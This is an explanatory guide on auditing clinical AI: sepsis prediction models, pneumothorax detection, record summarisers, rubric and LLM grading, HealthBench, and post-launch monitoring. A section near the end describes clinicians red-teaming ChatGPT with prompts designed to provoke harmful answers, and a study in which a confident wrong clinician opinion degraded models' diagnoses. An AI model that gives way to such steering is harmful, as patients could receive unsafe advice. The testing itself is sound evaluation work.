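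Even people who are looking for leakage can miss it. In the first version of their brain tumour study, Duong and colleagues found that 757 test images had copies in the training set. After they changed their software to recognise mirrored and rotated images, they found 1,269.

Experts probably have an advantage with mistakes such as splitting by slice or oversampling too early, because they know these mistakes exist. An expert who hears that a model is 99% accurate after training on 34 people will ask how the builder split the data. Once clinicians know that this question needs asking, they can learn to ask it in an afternoon.

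## Auditing a prediction model on local patients

A model may not perform as well at a particular hospital as it did in testing, even if the testing was sound, so an audit measures how well it works on local patients. The procedure is much the same for home-made and purchased models, although usually only the person who built a model can retrain it.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018 Epic, a large US vendor of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its fact sheet. In 2021, Michigan researchers tested the model on nearly 40,000 of their own hospital's admissions and got 0.63, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital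 Review. The model found 33% of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which are too imprecise to be useful to a hospital. Later tests by other groups were also disappointing. TechTarget describes a review of 22 studies of Epic's tools in which the sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65.

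The sepsis model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before a patient's treatment or tests, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024). One of its inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics, so its predictions may partly have reflected what doctors already suspected.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version beat the old one at all four, but the results varied a lot.

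| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, old version | 0.65 to 0.84 across the four sites | | | |
| AUROC, new version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would find fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and the software would not show this. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations used the new model in August 2025, and more than 100 still used the old one.

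### Nine steps

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure that runs from defining a model's purpose to deciding whether to keep using it. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for judging whether a test of a model is trustworthy. Its 18 questions about evaluation cover the patients, the model's inputs, the outcome and the analysis. A clinician can use them to check a vendor's study and then the plan for a local audit. The steps below draw on both papers.

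| Step | What the auditor ends up with | Who usually leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the use | One paragraph on the use, and a ranked list of harms | Clinician |
| 2. Collect cases | Every eligible patient in a fixed period, with reasons for exclusions | Data engineer |
| 3. Set the reference standard | Labels from people who haven't seen the model's output | Clinician |
| 4. Fix the threshold | A number, written down before anyone sees results | Clinician and statistician |
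| 5. Measure performance | Accuracy figures with margins of error | Statistician |
| 6. Compare subgroups | A list of groups that need a closer look | Statistician and clinician |
| 7. Read the errors | Patterns among missed cases and false alarms | Clinician |
| 8. Run a silent trial | Results on live patients | Data engineer |
| 9. Set stop limits | A rule for switching the model off | Clinician and statistician |

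A coding agent can help extract the data and do the calculations, but it can't determine whether a faint line on an X-ray is a pneumothorax or how much harm would follow if the model missed it.

### The use, the harms and the threshold

Suppose an emergency department wants to audit a pneumothorax model. The intended use might read: "The model flags adults' chest X-rays that may show a pneumothorax and moves them up the radiologist's queue. A radiologist still reads every X-ray." How much harm an error does depends on how the model is used. With this use, an X-ray with a missed pneumothorax waits its normal turn, and a false alarm delays another patient's X-ray. But if staff start to treat unflagged X-rays as normal, a miss becomes much more dangerous, so the auditor should list that misuse as a separate risk.

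Liu and colleagues rank risks with an engineering method called failure modes and effects analysis. In their example audit of a model that finds hip fractures, they scored each possible failure from 1 to 4 for severity and for frequency. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death, and a frequency of 4 meant several times a day. Combining the scores shows which risks to investigate first. The combined score doesn't measure safety, and they warn against treating any particular value as acceptable.

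The team also sets the threshold at this stage. *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2022) reports that sensitivity in the hip-fracture audit fell at the threshold chosen beforehand. An auditor who picked a new threshold after seeing the results could have hidden that fall.

### Collecting and labelling the cases

The auditor takes consecutive cases: every patient who meets the criteria between two dates, however difficult. The auditor should also count the patients for whom the model gave no usable result. Epic's new model can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. A sensitivity of 60% among the remaining cases means the model gave a warning for only about 42 of every 100 patients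 with sepsis.

Next, someone has to decide which patients had the disease, without seeing the model's output. For the pneumothorax audit, two radiologists could label each X-ray separately, with a third to settle disagreements. PROBAST+AI has a stricter criterion, that the people who determine the outcome do so without the model's input data. Radiologists who label the same X-rays the model analyzes can't meet this criterion, so comparing the model with their labels measures only whether it agrees with radiologists. If a patient had a CT scan soon after the X-ray, the auditor can use it to check the label, but patients who had CT scans are likely to be sicker than average.

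For diseases defined by hospital records, the choice of definition can change the result considerably. Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's new model on the same 198,494 hospital visits with three official definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Designed for | Sepsis cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
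| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

None of these results is wrong, but before the test, a clinician should choose the definition that most closely matches the patients the alert is meant to help.

A definition can also hide the worst errors. The version of Sepsis-3 that Wong and colleagues used counts a patient only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised therefore counts as healthy, and a correct alert for that patient counts as a false alarm. Reading a sample of full records can reveal such cases, but the sample has to be large enough. Dutta and colleagues confirmed their definitions on 35 records. Even if all 35 were correct, up to about 8% of the full set could still be wrong.

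### How many patients an audit needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on how many patients with the disease are in the audit. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the result reasonably well. At a prevalence of 5%:

| Diseased patients found | Sensitivity | 95% interval | Total patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% | 400 |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% | 1,000 |
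| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% | 4,000 |

With only 20 diseased patients, a model that misses 30% of cases could produce the same audit result as one that misses 3%. The auditor needs about four times as many patients to halve the width of the confidence interval.

To plan an audit, a clinician can use this approximation:

total patients ≈ 3.84 × s(1 − s) / (d² × prevalence)

Here s is the expected sensitivity and d is the acceptable margin of error. For a sensitivity of 90%, give or take 5 percentage points, at 5% prevalence, the formula gives about 2,770 patients. It relies on an approximation that works badly in small samples. If a model detects 18 of 20 cases, for example, the approximation gives an upper limit of 103% for sensitivity. The intervals in the table use Wilson's method, which avoids this problem.

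Labelling 4,000 X-rays at a minute each takes 67 hours per reader. Labelling every flagged X-ray and only a random sample of the others takes less time, but it gives a less precise estimate of the model's sensitivity. Suppose the model flags 560 X-rays and the team labels 1,000 of the 3,440 it left unflagged. If the sample contains six missed cases, all 3,440 probably contain about 20. Because six is a small number, the true total could be anywhere from about 8 to 45, which puts the sensitivity between 80% and 96%. This is a good point to ask a statistician.

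A larger sample reduces imprecision, but it can't correct bias, as Moons and colleagues emphasise. If the auditor left out everyone whose X-ray was hard to read, the estimate would be too high by the same amount whether the sample had 400 patients or 40,000.

### Measuring performance

Suppose the audit covers 4,000 X-rays, 200 of which show a pneumothorax. The model detects 180 of these and misses 20. It wrongly flags 380 of the other 3,800 and correctly classifies 3,420 as negative. The sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and the positive predictive value is 180 out of 560, or 32% (95% confidence interval 28% to 36%). The auditor should report the four counts as well as the percentages, so that readers can check them.

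If staff will see a predicted risk instead of a simple flag, the auditor also checks calibration, usually by grouping patients by predicted risk and comparing each group's average prediction with the share who had the disease. A home-made model can easily fail this check if its builder balanced the training data. For example, if a model was trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients and is well calibrated for that mix, a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to a real risk of only about 5% on a ward with 5% prevalence. PROBAST+AI therefore includes questions about whether the builder recalibrated such a model and whether the evaluation used data with the natural proportion of sick patients.

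Some scores look like probabilities but aren't. For example, Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 on Epic's sepsis scale, which runs from 0 to 100, doesn't mean a 60% risk.

### Net benefit

Sensitivity and specificity don't show whether using the model is better than doing without it. Decision-curve analysis answers this by weighing true alarms against false ones:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

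TP is the number of true alarms, FP the number of false alarms, and n the number of patients. The team chooses p, the lowest risk at which it would act. If p is 10%, the team accepts up to nine false alarms for each true one, so it treats the harm of a false alarm as one ninth of the benefit of a true one.

For the pneumothorax audit, the calculation is

180/4,000 − (380/4,000) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.045 − 0.011 = 0.034

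The model's net benefit is 0.034, which is equivalent to finding 34 pneumothoraces per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. This is better than flagging nobody, which has a net benefit of 0, or flagging everybody, which finds all 200 cases but raises 3,800 false alarms, for a net benefit of −0.056.

Suppose instead that an alarm led a doctor to insert a chest drain straight away. A false alarm would then harm the patient much more, so the team might accept only one for each true alarm. With the same flags, the net benefit would be 0.045 − 0.095 = −0.05, and the department would do better without the model.

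The formula also implies that a model is better than flagging nobody only if its positive predictive value is higher than p. At Michigan, 13% of the patients that Epic's new model flagged had sepsis, which is about seven false alarms for each true one. The alert is worth having only if staff would accept that many false alarms to find one patient with sepsis. A decision curve repeats the calculation for a range of values of p, so that people who disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable can each see the result for the value they prefer. Dutta and colleagues' curves showed a benefit only at low values of p, which apply when false alarms do little harm.

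### What subgroup results can show

Auditing subgroups requires a much larger sample. If a tenth of the patients in the pneumothorax audit are over 80, so are about 20 of the 200 diseased patients. Suppose the model finds 16 of those 20, a sensitivity of 80%, and 164 of the other 180, or 91%. The interval for the older group runs from 58% to 92%, so the model might be much worse for them or just as good. To measure sensitivity in this group as precisely as the overall figure, the audit would need 200 diseased patients over 80, and so about 40,000 X-rays.

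Testing many groups produces chance findings, just as testing many risk factors does. At the 5% significance level, ten independent comparisons have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using subgroup tests only to find groups that may be at risk, then confirming the finding in a larger sample. Finding no difference between groups is weak evidence that none exists if the audit was too small to detect one.

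Even very large audits can include groups with very few cases of the condition being predicted. In the Dutta study, only one of the 1,397 obstetric admissions met the Adult Sepsis Event definition, and the paper gives an AUROC of 0.04 for that group, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.05. The interval is narrow because the method redraws patients from the same data, where there is only one sepsis patient to draw. It therefore shows almost nothing about how the model would perform on another obstetric patient with sepsis.

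Age, sex and ethnicity are the easiest groups to check because hospitals already record them. Wong and colleagues checked these for Epic's new model and found no major differences beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. Groups defined by the clinical task can matter more, but often need extra labels. Liu and colleagues show a pneumothorax model with an AUROC of 0.94 on X-rays with a chest drain and 0.77 on those without, a difference that could be found only after someone had labelled the drains.

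A model's performance can also depend on where patients receive care. Two-thirds of the visits in the Dutta study were by emergency patients who went home the same day, few of whom had sepsis. The overall AUROC was 0.89 with these easy cases included, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

### Reading the errors

A doctor can read all 20 missed pneumothoraces in an afternoon, along with perhaps 50 of the false alarms and some cases the model got right. The doctor looks for what the errors have in common and for surprising mistakes, such as an obvious pneumothorax that the model missed.

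In the hip-fracture audit, the reader noticed many abnormal bones among the errors, such as bones deformed by Paget's disease. The team then labelled every abnormal hip in the dataset, including those the model had got right. The error rate was 50% for abnormal hips, compared with 2.5% overall. A standard comparison by age and sex might never have revealed this difference.

The additional labelling was essential. Suppose 12 of the 20 missed pneumothoraces came from patients lying on their backs. If 100 of the 180 found cases did too, the model found 89% of cases in these patients and 91% in everyone else, so position made little difference. If only 12 of the found cases did, the model found only half of the cases in these patients.

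Some apparent errors, where the model and the label disagree, will turn out to be wrong labels. Correcting just these labels can only raise the model's score, because wrong labels that the model matched remain in the data. A fairer approach is to relabel a random sample of all the cases, still without showing the reader the model's output.

The auditor can also test a suspicion by altering the input. If the model seems to react to the letter that marks left or right on an X-ray, the auditor can cover the letter and run the image again, without access to the model's code. Liu and colleagues think that submitting new cases and seeing the results gives most of the benefit of full access, and they consider the training data a low priority for an audit. A hospital can therefore audit a purchased model even if the vendor keeps its workings secret, as long as the vendor allows such tests.

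Depending on the pattern of errors, the team can exclude a type of patient, require a second human check, change the threshold or stop using the model. Excluding a group works only if staff can recognise its members before the model runs, and it can leave those patients with worse care. Someone who built the model can retrain it with more examples of the cases it missed, but then has to test it on new patients.

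### Running a silent trial

In a silent trial, the model runs on live patient data and stores its output where the staff treating those patients can't see it. Auditors can then check things they can't check with old records, such as whether the data arrive in time. For example, a pneumothorax model can't move an urgent X-ray up the queue if its result appears after the radiologist has read the image.

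Hiding the output also protects the reference standard. If staff see the alerts, a sepsis alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which help the patient meet the definition of sepsis. The model would then seem more accurate because its alert had influenced the diagnosis it was judged against. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, where the new model was already sending alerts. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on using one. The share of patients with sepsis stayed about the same after the hospitals switched versions, which is somewhat reassuring.

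Dutta and colleagues ran a silent trial, in which no clinician saw the model's scores. From March to August 2024, Epic's new model scored every adult in nine hospitals in the northeastern US every 15 minutes. The team did not change the model during the trial. At a threshold of 9, the model would have flagged 21% of all visits. It found 82% of the sepsis cases, but only 11% of flagged patients had sepsis. The typical warning came 3.4 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Before turning on alerts, a hospital can use such figures to decide whether it has enough nurses to respond to them.

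The trial also tested whether the model detected sepsis before the doctors did. The paper's discussion reports no significant loss of performance before staff recognised sepsis. In its results, however, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 falls from 0.89 to 0.75 when the analysis includes only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. An auditor should run this check on any model meant to give early warning.

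The auditor of a score that updates all day has to decide whether to count patients or predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises studies for leaving this part of validation incomplete. Counting patients usually means using each person's highest score, so a patient with 30 alerts counts once, even though nurses have to deal with all 30. In the Wong study, 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis at some point in their stay, but only 2% to 4% of the individual high scores came within four hours of it. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts but didn't make them much more accurate.

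For the pneumothorax model, the team would store each result with the time and the model's version number. If the department sees 50 pneumothoraces a month, the trial will take four months to reach 200. The team also needs to decide beforehand what to do if the hidden output reveals a case that the staff missed.

Good results in a silent trial don't show that patients will benefit, because nobody acts on the alerts. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests Epic's model improved outcomes. It found that the odds of dying from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced the alerts than before. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate by itself.

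### When to switch the model off

Liu and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on a minimum level of performance, below which the hospital immediately stops using the model. Deciding beforehand makes it harder to explain away bad results later. Some events, such as a patient dying after the model missed a large pneumothorax, should trigger a review even if they happen only once.

The limit has to allow for chance. Suppose the department stops the model if it finds fewer than 80% of cases in a month. With 50 cases a month, a model whose true sensitivity is still 90% would fall below the limit in about one month in a hundred. If its sensitivity dropped to 75%, the department would stop it in the first month about three times out of four. A clinic with only ten cases a month would stop a model with 90% sensitivity about once every 14 months. It could combine several months of data, but would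 then take longer to notice a real decline.

The rule also depends on someone continuing to identify the missed cases. The radiologists' final reports can provide labels, but the radiologists have now seen the model's flags, so the team should still have a small random sample labelled by people who haven't seen them. Stopping use of the model can also cause harm if staff have come to depend on it, so the plan should cover how they will work without it.

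### Which hospitals test their models

In 2023, 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own patients and 44% for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. The American Hospital Association's 2024 survey suggests some improvement. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 71% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 57% for bias. Including hospitals that tested only some of their models raises the figures to 82% and 74%.

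Only 41% of independent hospitals had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals that belong to a larger system. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and "tested" could mean anything from a full audit to a quick look at 20 patients. The survey didn't cover whether hospitals had the staff to do an audit.

Indirect evidence suggests that expertise affects whether hospitals test their models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to test models locally. The researchers think this is because building and testing take similar technical skills. A clinician who builds a model with a coding agent may not need those skills, so a hospital could have its own model but nobody who knows how to audit it.

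Liu and colleagues note that the standard medical curriculum doesn't cover the mix of clinical, statistical and computing skills that an audit requires. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists recommends that each department appoint a radiologist with the skills to audit its models regularly. A hospital with few people who have these skills can also match the effort it spends on auditing each model to the model's risk, as Jain, Goto and colleagues (2025) recommend for heart and stroke care. For example, a model that predicts missed appointments needs less scrutiny than one that sets the order in which radiologists read X-rays.

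### Audit software and registries

Free software can do most of the calculations. The package pmvalsampsize works out how many patients an audit needs, dcurves draws decision curves, and Fairlearn compares a model's performance between groups. Epic has released Seismometer, an open-source tool that lets hospitals examine a model's thresholds, accuracy and subgroup performance on their own data. It is convenient for hospitals that use Epic, but those auditing an Epic model with it are relying on a test written by the model's vendor.

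All four tools require some code, which a coding agent can write. A clinician can check the agent's work by entering the pneumothorax example above and seeing whether the program returns a net benefit of 0.034. None of these tools can detect incorrect labels or a non-consecutive patient sample, so they will produce a neat chart even from bad data.

The Health AI Register lists commercial radiology products and published evidence about them, which can help a hospital decide what to test, but it doesn't cover models that clinicians build themselves. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry collects results from participating sites and compares the AI's output with the radiologists' reports. A hospital can use it to see whether its results are unusual, which it couldn't learn from its own data alone. But a radiologist who has seen the AI's answer may be influenced by it, so agreement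 between the two can overstate the model's accuracy.

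## Auditing systems that produce text

An auditor can compare a sepsis model's score with what happened to the patient. A program that summarises medical records has no single correct output to compare against, because good doctors would summarise the same record differently. The share of important facts that a summary includes is roughly equivalent to sensitivity, but specificity has no equivalent because nobody can count all the false statements a summary could have contained but didn't.

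The output also varies between runs, because language models usually generate text partly at random. If a summariser leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy in one run out of five, an auditor who tests that record once has an 80% chance of missing the error.

The model can also change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* describes new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, released while some of the company's products still used the July versions. A hospital that recorded only "GPT-5.6 Sol" in its audit can't tell which version it tested.

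### Writing a rubric for each case

The auditor starts with real tasks, such as summarising the records of 100 consecutive emergency patients, and runs the model on each one several times. A clinician then writes a rubric for each record, listing what a good summary must contain and giving each item points according to its importance. Suppose a patient takes the blood thinner warfarin, is allergic to penicillin, and has a spot on the lung that needs another scan. Summary A leaves out the scan. Summary B includes everything but adds that the patient takes aspirin, which isn't in the record.

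| Criterion | Points | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the patient takes warfarin | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| States the penicillin allergy | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| States that the lung needs another scan | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Gives the reason for admission | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Adds a drug, result or diagnosis that isn't in the record | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Score out of 16 | | 12 (75%) | 8 (50%) |

Without the penalty in the last row, Summary B would get full marks. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) cites two benchmarks of medical documents in which penalties for unsupported additions account for most of the difference between the leading models.

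The auditor should also count omissions and false statements separately, because they often have different causes. A summariser may omit a test result because it never received the document, and a better language model wouldn't fix that. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Physicians had rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Individual systems made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a check for false statements alone would miss.

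Wu and colleagues weighted errors by severity, so that a missed emergency counted for more than a missed routine test. A local audit should do the same, and should also report the number of severe errors separately, because many well-handled details can offset one dangerous mistake in a total score. The researchers also changed details of each case in ways that didn't affect the correct advice, and every model did worse, so some reworded versions of the local cases are worth including.

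### Blind grading and agreement

Graders shouldn't know which model or version wrote a summary, or whether a person wrote it. At least two of them should grade the same sample independently, to show how much the result depends on the grader.

Simple percentages can exaggerate agreement when errors are rare. Suppose two doctors each find a serious error in 10 of 100 summaries, but only five of those summaries are the same. They agree on 90 of the 100, the five they both flagged and the 85 that neither did. If each had flagged ten at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

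kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa measures agreement between graders, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. Values like 0.44 are realistic for safety. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a Nigerian study, clinicians agreed less about safety (kappa 0.44 to 0.50) than about other qualities. The study suggests they differed in how much risk they tolerated and how much cautionary advice they expected. Graders can settle some of these differences beforehand by agreeing on what counts as severe and practising on a few cases.

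### An agent inside the health record

In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to test Hyperscribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts updates to the patient's record, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics, two for each of 823 cases. All but 87 of the cases came from real visits.

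For each case, a clinician compared three to five drafts without knowing which company's language model had produced them, chose the best and the worst, and then wrote a rubric. A language model used the rubric to score the best and worst drafts three times each. The team accepted the rubric only if the best draft's lowest score was higher than the worst draft's highest score. Clinicians typically spent 18 minutes on a case.

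*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the method, reports a median gap of 83% between the best and worst drafts. The gap partly reflects selection, because the team tested whether each rubric separated the two and discarded those that failed. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. Some clinicians felt they were looking for differences that didn't matter just to satisfy the test.

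The team compared seven versions of Hyperscribe, and the median score rose from 84% to 95%. The first four versions differed in their instructions and internal structure, but all scored 83% to 84%. Almost all of the improvement coincided with the fifth version, when the team moved to newer language models from the suppliers. Such an update could also make a system worse.

The median also obscures how poor the worst notes were. Even in the last three versions, a quarter of notes scored about 81% or less, and the standard deviation was 28 points or more, so some notes must have scored below 50%. An auditor should read the lowest-scoring notes first. The rubrics also awarded points but never deducted them, so an invented detail would not lower the score unless one of the criteria happened to cover it.

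The rubrics are part of what Shah and colleagues call a governance loop. Doctors report problems while using the program, engineers make a change, and the new version must be run on all 823 cases before release. One doctor reported that the program had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The team rewrote the program's instructions so that it would tell speakers apart, and changed the speech-recognition software. Only two later comments mentioned this kind of mistake.

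Doctors left 107 comments in about three months, and the share reporting errors fell from 79% to 30%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the comments came from early adopters and people may stop reporting errors they have got used to. The paper also lists "cross-patient data contamination", whose cause was unclear, among the problems that needed longer investigation. If one patient's information reached another's record, that could matter more than an 11-point rise in the median score.

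Canvas Medical, which develops Hyperscribe, funded the work. Four of the nine authors work for the company, and the other five helped evaluate the rubrics. The program's code is public, and the team plans to release the cases through PhysioNet, so others may be able to check the results.

### Language models as graders

Clinicians couldn't have graded the tens of thousands of notes in the Hyperscribe study, so a language model applied their rubrics. Whether such a grader can be trusted depends on how well it agrees with doctors.

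The largest comparison uses HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. For 29,511 pairs of answer and criterion, physicians judged whether the answer met the criterion. The measure of agreement is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". It is stricter than percentage agreement, since a grader that always answered "met" would match about 77% of the physicians' verdicts but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1, the original grader, scored 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, an open model, and 0.672 for physicians compared with one another.

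A language model can therefore agree with a doctor about as well as another doctor does, but doctors don't agree with each other very well. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians were split on 22.5% of the combinations. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A clinician who writes test cases can reduce disagreement a little by including all the relevant facts.

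Automated graders can be swayed by the length of an answer, as *InclusionMed* (2026) points out, so a wordy summary may get a better mark than it deserves. Different graders also give different scores, so *MeditronFO* compares models only when the same grader has marked them. A hospital that changes its grader should regrade the old answers. A grader's scores can also be consistent but inaccurate. Hyperscribe's grader usually gave a note the same score twice, but it could have made the same mistake both times.

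Language models can also write the rubrics, at about $0.02 each compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. Shah and colleagues compared how different rubrics ranked the same ten notes, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relationship. For the last three versions of Hyperscribe, a clinician's rubric agreed with the model's (0.42 to 0.46) at least as well as with another clinician's (0.38 to 0.43). For the first four versions, clinicians' rubrics agreed better with each other than with the model's. Part of the change came from the notes improving, which made them harder to rank. A tau of 0.42 means that two rubrics put about 71% of pairs of notes in the same order, if there are no ties, compared with 50% by chance. Tau doesn't measure whether either rubric would catch a dangerous error.

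A clinician can test a grader by planting errors, such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy, in 50 good summaries and counting how many the grader finds.

### HealthBench and its limits

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. The criteria add points for good content and subtract points for bad content. HealthBench is free to use, and researchers have applied it to other systems. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's criteria to grade 3,474 of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results.

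In April 2026, OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 difficult cases in which clinicians ask for help with patient care, documentation or research. About a third come from physicians who were deliberately trying to find faults. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), GPT-5.4 grades the answers, long answers lose points, and each score averages eight answers per case because the output varies.

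| | HealthBench Professional score, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Physicians with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians, running on GPT-5.4 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |

The first three scores are from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The last is from LLM Reference and is for a model OpenAI has since replaced. LLM Reference warns that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published scores aren't comparable. OpenAI built the test and uses one of its own models to grade it.

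An answer can be safe but still miss many of the points in a rubric, so a score of 59 doesn't mean that 41% of answers are unsafe. OpenAI also chose the benchmark cases partly for their difficulty. In a separate test before the release of ChatGPT for Clinicians, physicians rated 99.6% of responses as safe and accurate, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*.

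A public benchmark can help a hospital choose a model, but it can't replace testing on local cases. *ClinConsensus* (2026) notes that the original HealthBench conversations are largely model-generated. They also don't include the hospital's own records, abbreviations or guidelines. A benchmark tests the language model without the software around it, so a summariser's HealthBench score won't show whether it can open pathology reports. Developers can train on public cases, so Wu and colleagues kept some of theirs private.

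### Clinicians who try to make the system fail

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means deliberately looking for requests that produce harmful or false answers. Clinicians are useful for this because they know which plausible requests are risky. For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025), 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals wrote 376 prompts based on real clinical situations. Six medically trained reviewers then checked the 1,504 responses for problems with safety, privacy, accuracy and bias.

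They judged 20.1% of the responses inappropriate. The rate was 25.8% for GPT-3.5, 16% for GPT-4, and 17.8% for GPT-4 with internet access. The review *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* reports that false statements accounted for about half of the inappropriate responses, and that indirect questions in an assertive tone were effective at provoking them. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the participants were trying to cause failures. The models are also now several generations old.

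Newer models still have a related weakness. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 models by adding a clinician's opinion to the case. A correct opinion improved the diagnosis in all 21, but a wrong one made it worse in 14. The researchers also told three of the models that the clinician was unsure, which restored the lost accuracy. A team auditing a diagnostic chatbot can repeat the experiment by adding a confident wrong diagnosis to 20 local cases. The team should add any cases the chatbot fails to its permanent test set and rerun them after every update.

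### When the complaints stop

An audit before launch can't cover everything that staff will ask, so someone has to keep checking the system after launch. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a university hospital in Brussels that finds information in patients' records, summarises it and drafts notes. It runs an open model on the hospital's own server, so the hospital decides when to update it. Before each update, the team tests the new model on exam questions and internal tasks, and then a group of experienced users tries it on real work.

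Users could rate any answer. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%. The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students, and 1,028 people used it over five months. They left only 190 ratings, covering less than 1% of the answers. These ratings were no more favourable, with 100 negative and 90 positive, so the drop in ratings doesn't show that the answers had become safer. Griot and colleagues think that the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen, and that busy staff rarely rate an answer that seems good enough.

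A response can contain an error and still get a positive rating. One physician in the pilot gave a thumbs-up and then commented that the assistant had wrongly described an eye operation. Omissions were the most common reason given for a negative rating, but users can report an omission only if they already know what is missing.

Griot and colleagues suggest reading a random sample of conversations and having a second model look for unsafe ones. Reading records takes time but finds more problems. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used an AI assistant. They found that the assistant made false statements in 3.4% of the records, often because it had misread an abbreviation or a drug name, and actively harmful recommendations in 7.8%. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 ended up in the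 final notes.

An audit sample has to include ordinary cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in which experts read 1,000 outputs linked to an AI assistant's red alerts and rated 4.2% as somewhat or clearly unsafe. That figure doesn't measure how often the assistant failed to raise an alert when it should have.

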